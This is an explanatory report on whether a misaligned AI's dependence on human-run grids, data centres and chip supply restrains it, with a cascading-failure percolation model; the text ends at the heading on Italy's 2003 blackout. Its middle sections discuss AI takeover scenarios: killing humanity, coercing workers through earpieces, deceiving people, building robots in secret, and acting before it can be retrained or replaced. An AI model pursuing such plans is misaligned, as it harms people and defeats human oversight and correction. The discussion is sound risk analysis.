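# Human-maintained infrastructure as a restraint on misaligned AI: what models and cases of cascading failure show

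## The question, and what a cascading failure is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips in data centres that draw power from electricity grids, and people build, operate and repair nearly all of this infrastructure. Some researchers think this dependence on people could restrain misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. They are particularly concerned with rogue AI, a misaligned AI that acts outside human control. Others doubt that the restraint would protect anyone. People depend on the same grids and networks, so an AI that damaged that infrastructure might hurt people well before it hurt itself.

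If everyone who maintains the grid, the data centres and the chip factories stopped work tomorrow, faults that repair crews normally clear would pile up on the grid until the power failed. Data centres would switch to batteries and diesel generators, then shut down when the diesel ran out. A site that kept its power would still lose chips as they failed, with nobody to replace them. But people would lose electricity too, along with other services that depend on it. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives water distribution and transport as examples. It is not obvious whether the AI or the people would be in trouble first.

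One answer is that reliance on people restrains the AI. An AI that planned ahead would have a reason to leave the people who run the grid alone, at least until machines could do their jobs, because killing or crippling them would cut off its own power supply. An essay from the research group AI Impacts argues along these lines. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation lists the ability to carry on without human support as one of four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

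The rival answer is that an AI can cause failures that reach people before they reach the AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point to linked networks where damage to a few parts spreads widely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how a local disruption could spread from electricity to communications, then to food and health care. An AI could cause such a failure without intending it, and might not survive the result.

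A person could accept both answers, because an AI could be both fragile and dangerous. The claim about reliance is mostly about what a far-sighted AI would choose to do, and is most relevant to extinction, while the claim about failures is about what happens to people once something breaks, whatever the AI chose.

### What a data centre needs, and who supplies it

Data centres get most of their electricity from power companies and grid operators. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 by 2030, around 3% of world demand. Data centres also have backup power on site. When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), typically a bank of batteries, takes over at once while generators start up.

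Those reserves can themselves cause outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) draws on surveys of data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, where all three authors work. In the 2025 survey, power problems were the main cause of 45% of the operators' most recent damaging outages, and the most common sources were UPS systems, generators and the switches between power sources. Some developers are now building their own gas-fired plants, which the IEA thinks could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Those developers would still depend on people to deliver the gas and on a supply of turbines, which are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025.

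Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. A single AI server rack is about the size of a large refrigerator, and the IEA compares its heat to the output of 30 natural gas boilers. The site's own staff and contractors run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that carry the heat away. *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that even a brief interruption in cooling can force systems built on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) to slow down or shut off.

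Telecoms companies own most of the cables that carry data in and out of data centres. Damage to fibre and cables was the leading cause of the publicly reported outages that Donnellan and colleagues collected for 2025. A data centre operator can do little about a broken cable on the seabed. An AI confined to one building could keep computing without its network connection, but it could not do much to the outside world.

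Large AI clusters also need spare parts, because their chips fail often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, explains that the machines training an AI model work in lockstep, so one failed GPU or communication error can halt the whole job. The paper cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware fails each month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

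If those rates held steady, with no repairs and every failure permanent, roughly 54% to 78% of the hardware would still work after a year (0.95¹² to 0.98¹²). The real loss would be smaller, since not every failure needs the vendor. Hardware failures could also end a training run without disabling the AI, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than its training took.

Software has taken over part of the repair work. *SIGMA* (2025) reports on a training platform with up to 2,144 AI chips, where automation cut the average time for returning a faulty machine to service from about 56 hours to 5 over six months. That figure assumes a replacement is already available. In practice, the main delay was the outside company's schedule for servicing the chips, which the platform's software could not shorten.

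Losing the supply of new chips would harm an AI more slowly than losing its other inputs. AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU at about five to seven years, so the AI would lose little at first. Chip production is very hard to restart, though. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck. Lee adds that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like the settings a specific machine needs, and that textbooks alone might not replace that knowledge. Other firms supply the memory that goes with the processors, and all of these manufacturers depend on mines and wafer makers. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

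People work at every one of these points, and they cause failures as well as repair them. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to their outages. Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and reproduce themselves if every human died. Until such systems exist, the chain depends on people continuing to work.

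### Cascades and common-mode failures

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part disables others that need it. Grid operators use the word for failures within a single network. The Canadian operator AESO defines it as the "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" after an incident at any location, as quoted in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*. Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008), in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, reserve the term for failures that cross from one infrastructure into another. An AI could be involved in either kind. Laprie and colleagues show how far a cascade can spread with an example from November 2006, when the shutdown of one high-voltage line in Germany led to power failures in France, Italy and parts of five other European countries, and in Morocco. About ten million customers lost power.

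Cascades spread along dependency links. A dependency link is a connection through which the failure of one part makes another part fail, such as the supply line from a substation to a water pump. Many connections are not dependency links. A road joins two towns, for example, but if one town floods, the other can usually carry on. Buffers slow a cascade down. A buffer is a store or reserve that delays failure after a supply stops, such as diesel in a tank, spare chips in a warehouse or food in a kitchen cupboard. The delay gives people time to make repairs, but the failure still happens if nobody makes them.

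In a common-mode failure, many parts fail together because they share a design, a setting or a supplier, without one causing the next. A motorway pile-up is a cascade, because the first car stops suddenly, the second hits it, and the third hits the second. It is a common-mode failure when ten cars on the same street won't start on a freezing morning because they all have the same low-quality battery. If the second driver in the pile-up brakes in time, everyone behind may be spared, but jump-starting one frozen car does nothing for the other nine. Leaving more distance between cars helps prevent pile-ups, whereas the owners of the frozen cars would have been helped by buying different batteries.

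Engineers distinguish "common mode" from "common cause" failures. The international standard quoted in IADC's *Common Mode Failures* uses "common mode" for different items failing in the same way, possibly for different reasons. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* uses "common cause" for failures, usually of identical parts, that share a cause. For AI and infrastructure, the shared cause is what matters, so one term is enough for both.

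Such failures are dangerous because they defeat backups. If two generators of the same model share a fault, it can disable both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists common-cause failures among the significant reasons why safety systems at nuclear plants are unavailable. Kolt and colleagues point out that many AI products rest on the same foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses), so a single defect can surface in many places at once. A common-mode failure can also start a cascade. If the frozen cars belong to the crew who repair the grid, the bad batteries can delay repairs and leave other people without power.

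### Three questions for every case

To compare failures as different as a blackout and a chip shortage, it helps to ask who depends on whom, who fails first, and who can repair the damage.

An outage at CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange, shows how cascading failures work, although AI had no part in it. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that on 28 November 2025 trading in everything from gold to interest rates stopped for more than ten hours. The exchange depended on a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which in turn depended on staff and contractors to drain the cooling towers before freezing weather. They did not follow the procedure. The cooling failed and took down markets from Tokyo to London, although the building never lost power. Repairs required extra engineers and equipment, and according to CME the first attempts made things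 worse and caused several chillers to fail. CME had a backup site in the New York area but did not switch to it because it expected a short outage.

Dependence is one-sided when AI computing needs human-run infrastructure but that infrastructure can run without AI, and mutual when each needs the other. Laprie and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a grid whose computer systems have failed may keep running in a weakened state, possibly under manual control. Grids may differ in whether they have this fallback, and a given grid may gain or lose it. Kolt and colleagues raise the case of AI systems that control the water supply for cooling data centres, including those on which AI runs. That arrangement would make a one-sided dependence mutual.

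The AI's dependence on us answers only the first question. Homes and data centres draw power from the same grid, so which fails first depends on how long each can run without it. A data centre with working generators and full diesel tanks may well outlast a block of flats whose water comes from an electric pump. The AI would fail eventually, but people whose medical equipment has only a few hours of battery left could be harmed before then.

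It also doesn't settle who can make repairs. People have the advantage here because they have the training and the parts, but they also need phones, fuel and somebody to direct them, and without these they may be unable to reach the substation that needs repair. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can slow the emergency response, which then prolongs the communications failure. Something similar can happen with computer controls. Laprie and colleagues note that failed monitoring software was one of the immediate causes of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, because it kept operators from containing trouble on the power lines before it spread. In their model, recovering from that kind of failure means restoring both the computers and the grid.

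Dependence on human-maintained infrastructure also restrains an AI only if the AI takes that dependence into account. An AI that trips a power grid by mistake has not weighed the effect on its own survival.

No study appears to test the whole question by putting a misaligned AI, the infrastructure it runs on and the people who share that infrastructure in one experiment or model. The evidence comes separately from network models, past failures of grids, supply chains and cloud services, and arguments about what an AI would do. These sources do not fit together perfectly. Donnellan and colleagues mostly leave the new AI data centres out of their analysis, because most opened only recently and nobody yet understands well how often or why they fail. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that results from models of linked networks do not by themselves establish a path to extinction or permanent collapse.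 Anyone who applies such a model to real infrastructure has to show that the dependencies in it exist and that the protections around them would fail.

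## The dispute over whether AI could outlast the people who maintain it

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential proponent of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, compares losing a conflict with such an AI to a world where "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". Jeffrey Heninger argues in an essay for AI Impacts that if this literally happened in a society like today's, it would be a form of murder-suicide. The AI would lose too, because nobody would run the power plants, replace their broken parts or manufacture the replacements.

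The chips would last for several years, but Heninger thinks they would be very hard to replace. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can do each step of making them. Their engineers learn much of the work from each other and don't write it down, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that two chip designers may depend on the same factory, so having more suppliers does not necessarily help.

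### Four objections and Heninger's replies

Heninger accepts that a clever enough AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but thinks it could not be confident of this without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, because running a chip factory takes experience as well as physical ability.

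That reply assumes that the AI can safely wait. An AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it next month would face a risk whether it acted or waited, and might prefer to act even if it had to rely on untested robots. Heninger does not discuss this case.

The AI could also practise before it attacked anyone. Heninger thinks people would notice, because an AI running its own chip factory or power grid is much easier to spot than one lying about its goals. This is convincing for a secret factory but less so for practice that people pay for, and companies have good commercial reasons to let AI learn repair and manufacturing. Heninger considers it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to design von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), but a request to automate the night shift at a chip factory would look far more ordinary.

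The AI might enslave skilled workers instead of replacing them, or persuade them to help until it had learned their jobs. Heninger replies that it would need all the relevant people, across many countries, and that this seems much harder than persuading a small group it chose itself.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger points out that the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone relies on long-term goals. An AI that wants something in the distant future has a reason to gather resources, remove anyone who might interfere, and stay alive. If an AI has no long-term goals, there is less reason to expect it to kill everyone or to protect itself. He admits that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do the same.

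In his essay, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI could become independent of human infrastructure without difficulty. In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form microscopic machines that build further machines. Such an AI could stop depending on people before it killed them, so the dependence Heninger describes would not restrain it. The two mainly disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to become independent and whether anyone would notice in advance.

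### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

A commenter on Heninger's essay complains that he misses "obvious partial mitigations" because he never tries to solve the AI's problems from its position. For example, an AI might only have to keep a few chips running at first, rather than replace the whole economy.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) discusses an AI that needs very little computing power, a "brain in a box in a basement". A reader argued in the comments that logistics would hold back even a superintelligent AI. Byrnes asked the reader to imagine that everyone has died, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, which runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new chip and panel runs another copy of the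 AI. The robots also build more robots from scrap and repair each other. Byrnes asked what exactly would go wrong within weeks or months.

The critic replied that the AI would lose electricity, because the grid would collapse within days and the generators would break down within weeks or months. The evidence the critic linked to was two Reddit threads, one of them in a forum about surviving zombies. But Byrnes had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need the grid. The critic had missed this, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, although painfully and slowly.

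The power supply in this scenario is reasonably plausible. A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 17 kilowatt-hours a day, while a 400-watt solar panel might produce a little under two kilowatt-hours a day on average. Running one chip continuously would therefore take around ten panels, roughly one roof's worth, and a lot of batteries. Byrnes says home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and other common parts.

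Worn-out chips would not stop the AI quickly either. If it started with 100 million GPUs, fewer than Byrnes assumes, and 5% of the working ones failed each month without being repaired, about 210,000 would still work after ten years and about 450 after twenty. That failure rate is the worst in IBM's experience. An AI that needed only a few GPUs would have well over a decade to learn how to make more. Byrnes thinks it would have longer, because GPUs can last for decades and the AI would take very good care of them.

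Byrnes also thinks the AI could use a much simpler kind of factory, based on electron-beam lithography, which draws chip patterns with a beam of electrons. He considers the machines for this far easier to build than the ones that make today's best chips. They are too slow for companies that have to compete on cost, but an AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouses with them.

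The story depends heavily on a mind that capable fitting on one chip. The critic expects the first dangerous AIs to need far more computing, which would tie them to large data centres, and thinks people will already have lost control by the time a superintelligent AI can run on a home computer. The robots are another weak point, because two of the same design could share a fault, and that common-mode failure would leave the AI unable to do physical work. Byrnes, however, expects a real AI to have many such outposts around the world. He notes that students have built $20,000 fingerless robots that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. Taking panels off a roof and rewiring them is harder than cooking, and the AI would have to manage it before its first robots wore out.

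A large AI might survive the loss of the grid too, if its data centre had its own power. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes sites with about 90% solar generation, 10% natural gas, and batteries. After the gas ran out, such a site might have to slow its computing in cloudy weather, but it would not shut down within days, as the critic predicted it would. Its pumps and power electronics would still break, and it would need robots on site to repair them.

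Neither Byrnes nor the critic gives a reason to think the AI would be safe without human maintainers. It would still be taking the gamble Heninger describes, because it would have to do repair work it had never practised. Byrnes shows that the gamble might be much smaller than Heninger suggests if the AI needs very little computing. An AI that needs a large data centre would find it harder to survive.

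### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer of RAND worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how an AI could kill everyone. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove this wrong. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and that they did not count the collapse of society as success.

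RAND researchers considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would still leave survivors. They found disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers also calculated that a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat", although the researchers could not say how AI would help bring it about.

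According to Vermeer, the AI would need four things in any of these scenarios:

1. Extinction as a goal.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI missing any one of them would fail. The fourth matters because the killing would take time. After most people had died, the AI would still have to track down the rest, with nobody left to maintain its machines. In the disease scenario, the team expected that the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down", as quoted by The Sociable.

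This supports Heninger's claim about today's AI without relying on the AI's motives, because even an AI that did not care about surviving would fail to kill everyone. But it does little to rule out disasters short of extinction, since billions of people could die before the infrastructure shut down.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, criticised RAND for limiting a superintelligent AI to three methods that RAND's researchers had thought of. Its main objection was that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in their way. It gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The group argued that an AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. It also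 doubted that an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, since it might hire people to do it.

The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could carry out further threats. An AI would have to show that it could carry out its own threats while depending on the people it threatened for electricity. Still, the criticism shows that the fourth requirement applies only to an AI that wants everyone dead. An AI that took control and left people alive would still have people to maintain it.

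### Self-sufficient AI, in ten years or fifty

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a harder test than survival, since the AIs would also have to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. At first they might shrink their software to fit more copies onto existing chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new power stations. Byrnes's scavengers might survive for years before they passed this test.

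To count as self-sufficient, Cotra says, AI must also have taken over the work. An AI that could run a power station's repair robots would not qualify if people still did the repairs. She expects AI to take over such work within a couple of years of becoming able to do it, because AI companies and chip makers will hurry to automate anything they can. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

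The journalist Timothy Lee strongly disagrees with Cotra. In their conversation, he gives less than a 10% chance that AI will be able to outlast its human maintainers within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen. The gap is surprising given how much the two agree on. By Cotra's account, Lee would not be surprised if AI were intelligent enough within ten years. His doubts are mainly about robot bodies.

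Lee's first concern is that current robots are nowhere near matching human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

Lee describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. For many tasks, he says, a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the job, as long as a person carries the parts to it. That would leave people essential for a long time, even in a heavily automated factory.

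Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether AI could replace the unwritten knowledge of chip workers. Lee thinks that if those workers all disappeared, everyone else might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra thinks AI might do better, either because companies had already trained it on these tasks to profit from automating them, or because it was good enough at learning to work them out by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that replacing the workers would make a factory much more profitable. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC cannot keep up with demand.

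Lee estimates that building enough robots would take 10 to 20 years, starting from a prototype with human-like abilities and ending with between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production were doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it starts, but not that improvement in repairs does.

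Cotra sees another route, in which AIs direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This resembles Yudkowsky's example and would avoid the problem of robot hands. Lee thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

### What robot makers shipped in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Their number has since risen. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. In September the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory that it says can make over 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026).

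However, counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports just over 22,000 for the first half of 2026. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone over the same six months.

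Even at the lower figures, makers could ship a total of about 100 million robots by the end of 2036 if they shipped 50,000 in 2026 and doubled that every year. That total is at the bottom of Lee's range and close to Cotra's ten-year mark. The market research firm Berg Insight expects slower growth, to 26 million a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Annual doubling would reach that rate about five years earlier.

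These totals count robots that have left the factory, including any that have since broken down. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If every robot lasted a week and nobody repaired it, 26 million new ones a year would keep about half a million working at any time. If each lasted ten years, the same factories could keep 260 million working.

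Most of the humanoid robots sold so far do not seem to do much work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that at most a few thousand are working. Customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids commercially for longer than its rivals, reported revenue of only $174,362 for the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its flagship customer. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter also show most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues.

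Some of the things Cotra wanted to watch have progressed. Amazon is running a 62-billion-parameter AI model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub, and Tu (2026), in *Robotics makers race to commercialize dexterous hands for Physical AI*, describes companies competing to turn better robot hands into products. Neither report shows that a robot can repair a power line. The growth in numbers supports Cotra's view, but the lack of useful work supports Lee's. He would probably say that his 10 to 20 years have not started yet.

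An AI might try to build its robots in secret. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin describes an AI that takes over a single country through a human puppet and then has robots build more robots, probably underground. A government under its control might keep inspectors out, which weakens Heninger's claim that people would notice. Turchin suggests this could take around a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. But he also says the robots would have to grow into something comparable to the whole world economy, and a year seems far too short when the entire industry shipped about 38,000 robots in nine months. Building underground would also rule out the solar power that Byrnes relies on.

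### Needing people's labour without needing their consent

Turchin notes that an AI without any robots could kill everyone, and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. It would need robots that can run everything only if it wanted to rule a world with no people in it. Heninger's argument therefore gives an AI a reason not to kill the people who maintain it, but no reason to leave them free.

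Cotra imagines AIs that depend on a thousand or a few thousand people for unskilled work, while millions of robots do the rest. The people would wear cameras on their heads and take directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take many more people. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people would have to climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables. He suggests tens of millions of people at one point, and later says he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. He adds that if a thousand people were enough, the AI could manage with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

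Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to maintain them, which could be less than 1% of the world population of about 8 billion. The real number might be higher, because those workers need food and medical care, and their successors need training. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of people AIs depend on and track how the number changes. She thinks that if it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could become very important in a takeover.

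Most of these workers already help keep AI running without having agreed to anything about AI. A technician repairs a power line for the wages, and the repair benefits a nearby data centre along with everyone else. This is a problem for Heninger's reply that an AI would need to get all the skilled workers to cooperate. As long as they keep going to work, the AI doesn't need to persuade them of anything and only has to avoid giving them a reason to stop.

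An AI with money could also hire people for new jobs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers AI systems that could earn enough to keep themselves running and expand without human involvement. People would still maintain these systems' servers, perhaps without knowing who the customer was. Byrnes thinks a superintelligent AI could earn or steal a great deal of money within days or weeks, and could bribe, threaten or trick people as well as hire them.

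An AI could easily deceive people doing ordinary jobs, but would find it harder with unusual ones. An electrician has little reason to ask what a data centre is computing, but people building an underground robot factory would have more questions, and any one of them might tell outsiders about it. RAND's third requirement, that the AI persuade people to help and to hide its actions, would be much harder to meet with thousands of people than with ten.

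Coercion has worked on a large scale before. Byrnes gives the example of Stalin, who gained control of Russia without superhuman intelligence, although other people could in principle have stopped him. His critic replies that Stalin took a long time, had allies and a powerful party post, and could rely on existing industry. These are good reasons to expect an AI takeover to be slow, but they don't suggest that workers would refuse to cooperate afterward. Lee doesn't think people would put up with being directed through earpieces, and hopes they wouldn't, but gives no reason.

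To restrain an AI by withholding their labour, workers would have to know that something was wrong, agree to stop work, and be able to bear the consequences. The last condition would be hard for grid workers to meet, because letting the grid fail would cut off power to their own homes. It would be easier for data centre staff, who could stop maintaining one site without affecting the town's electricity. Chip makers could also stop production without cutting anyone's power, but an AI whose existing chips would last several years could probably keep running for longer than the workers could go without pay.

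In an earlier essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader suggested considering a ban on robots that can do such work, so that computers "still need us to maintain them". A ban might keep AI dependent on human labour for longer. That dependence would give a misaligned AI reason to keep its maintenance workers alive, but also to prevent them from quitting.

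## A model of two networks that need each other, and Italy's blackout of 2003

Heninger's argument concerns one-sided dependence, but dependence can also be mutual, as when computers need electricity and the grid needs computers to control it. The best-known model of mutual dependence is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), a preprint of a paper that Nature published in 2010. In the model, two networks that depend on each other can collapse completely after damage that either would have survived alone. The Nature paper uses Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 as its real-world example, but the official inquiry describes a rather different chain of events.

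### How a single network falls apart

Percolation theory describes how much of a network stays connected as it loses nodes, which might be substations or computers. Links join some of the nodes, and k is the average number of links per node. In the simplest case, a random network, every pair of nodes has the same small chance of being linked.

If a share 1 − p of the nodes fails at random, the surviving share p breaks up into clusters. If enough nodes survive, one cluster, called the giant component, is far larger than the rest. The model treats only the giant component as working, so a substation in a small detached cluster counts as failed even if nothing is wrong with it.

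The size of the giant component follows from a short argument. Let S be the share of the original nodes that belong to it. A node belongs if it survived, which has probability p, and if at least one of its links leads to another member. On average kS of its links do, and in a random network the chance that none do is e^(−kS). Therefore

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

When S is very small, the right-hand side is close to pkS. If pk is less than 1, the right-hand side is smaller than S for every positive S, so the only solution is S = 0. The giant component therefore disappears when p falls below 1/k, the percolation threshold.

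A single network with four links per node keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes have failed. The component shrinks smoothly as nodes fail. It contains about 9% of the original network when 30% of the nodes survive, and about 2% when 26% survive.

### Two networks and their rounds of failure

Buldyrev and colleagues take two random networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A could be a set of power stations and B the computers that control them. Each node in A has one partner in B, chosen at random, and neither partner can work without the other. These pairings are the dependency links. Failures then spread in rounds:

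1. A share 1 − p of A's nodes fails at random, and their partners in B fail too.
2. What is left of A breaks into clusters. Every node outside A's giant component fails, and so does its partner in B.
3. Those losses break up B. Every node outside B's giant component fails, and so does its partner in A.
4. A may now break up further, and the damage goes back and forth until a round removes nothing.

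The pairs that remain form the mutually connected giant component. Any pair in it can be reached from any other by following only A's links, and also by following only B's.

If k = 4 for both networks and 30% of the nodes fail, then p = 0.7. In the first round only A's links matter, and the single-network equation gives S = 0.65. B's links are independent of A's, so the remaining 65% of B's nodes are a random sample with respect to B's links. Replacing 0.7 with 0.65 in the equation gives 59% after the second round.

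By the third round, B has just lost about 10% of its remaining nodes, and this loss is random with respect to A's links. Buldyrev and colleagues combine it with the original damage, which gives 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63. They do this because the nodes left in A have already survived one break-up, so they are better connected than a random 59% of A would be. With 0.63 as the input, the equation gives 57%, and after a few more rounds the pair settles at 56%.

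If 40% of the nodes fail at the start, the same calculation ends very differently:

| Round | Still working after 30% fail | Still working after 40% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 53% |
| 2 | 59% | 43% |
| 3 | 57% | 39% |
| 4 | 56% | 36% |
| 5 | 56% | 34% |
| 10 | 56% | 27% |
| 13 | 56% | 18% |
| 14 | 56% | 11% |
| 15 | 56% | 0% |

In a single network, the failures would have stopped at the first round, with 53% of the nodes still working. The coupled pair loses a few percentage points a round for many rounds, then collapses completely. By round 15, the damage to A is equivalent to leaving only 22% of its nodes, below the 25% that even a single network needs.

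These figures are for infinitely large networks. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review by some of the same researchers, shows simulations with 128,000 nodes just below the threshold. The giant component stays on a plateau for many rounds before dropping to zero, although in some runs it survives by chance.

### Why the collapse is sudden

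The final size of the mutually connected giant component follows from the same argument as before, with one more condition. A pair belongs if it survived the initial damage, if A's links connect it to another member, and if B's links do too. The two networks are wired independently, so the probabilities multiply:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

To find the threshold, write s for kS and rearrange the equation:

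pk = s / (1 − e^(−s))².

The left-hand side is the average number of links each node would have to surviving nodes after the initial damage. The right-hand side is the average number needed to sustain a giant component of a given size. That number is about 2.7 for s = 2, 3.2 for s = 0.5, and 11 for s = 0.1, so a small giant component is harder to sustain than a medium-sized one.

The requirement is lowest where e^s = 1 + 2s, which gives s = 1.2564 and pk = 2.4554, so the threshold is p = 2.4554/k. Buldyrev and colleagues get the same numbers by finding where a curve just touches a straight line. At this threshold, the giant component still contains a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes, but with slightly more damage there is no giant component.

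For k = 4, the threshold is p = 0.614, so the pair collapses once about 39% of the nodes have failed, compared with 75% for a single network. At that point, the working share drops from 31% straight to zero.

The drop is sudden because the equation squares a node's chance of having a link to the giant component. In a single network, halving the component when it is already small roughly halves that chance. In the coupled pair, a node needs a link in both networks, so halving the component cuts the chance of having both to about a quarter. Because this chance falls faster than the component's size, a component that gets small enough keeps shrinking until it is gone.

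### Why hubs stop helping

Many real networks have hubs, which are nodes with far more links than average. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures because most of the nodes that fail are not hubs, and the few hubs that survive hold the rest together. For some very large networks of this kind, known as scale-free networks, the percolation threshold is zero, which means the giant component survives any share of random failures short of 100%. Havlin and colleagues give this as a reason why the Internet withstands random failures well.

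Coupling removes much of this protection. A power station with 100 links might have a control computer with only one. If that link leads to a computer that fails, the control computer fails too, and then the power station fails and all its links are lost. Buldyrev and colleagues add that if the average number of links stays the same, a network with more hubs must also have more nodes with few links, and those nodes are easily cut off. In their simulations with an average of four links per node, coupled networks withstood less damage when the links were spread more unequally.

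The result depends on pairing nodes at random. An engineer would be unlikely to connect a country's most important power station to the worst-connected computer. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a later review co-written by Buldyrev and Havlin, reports that coupled networks are considerably more robust when hubs can run without a partner.

### What happened in Italy

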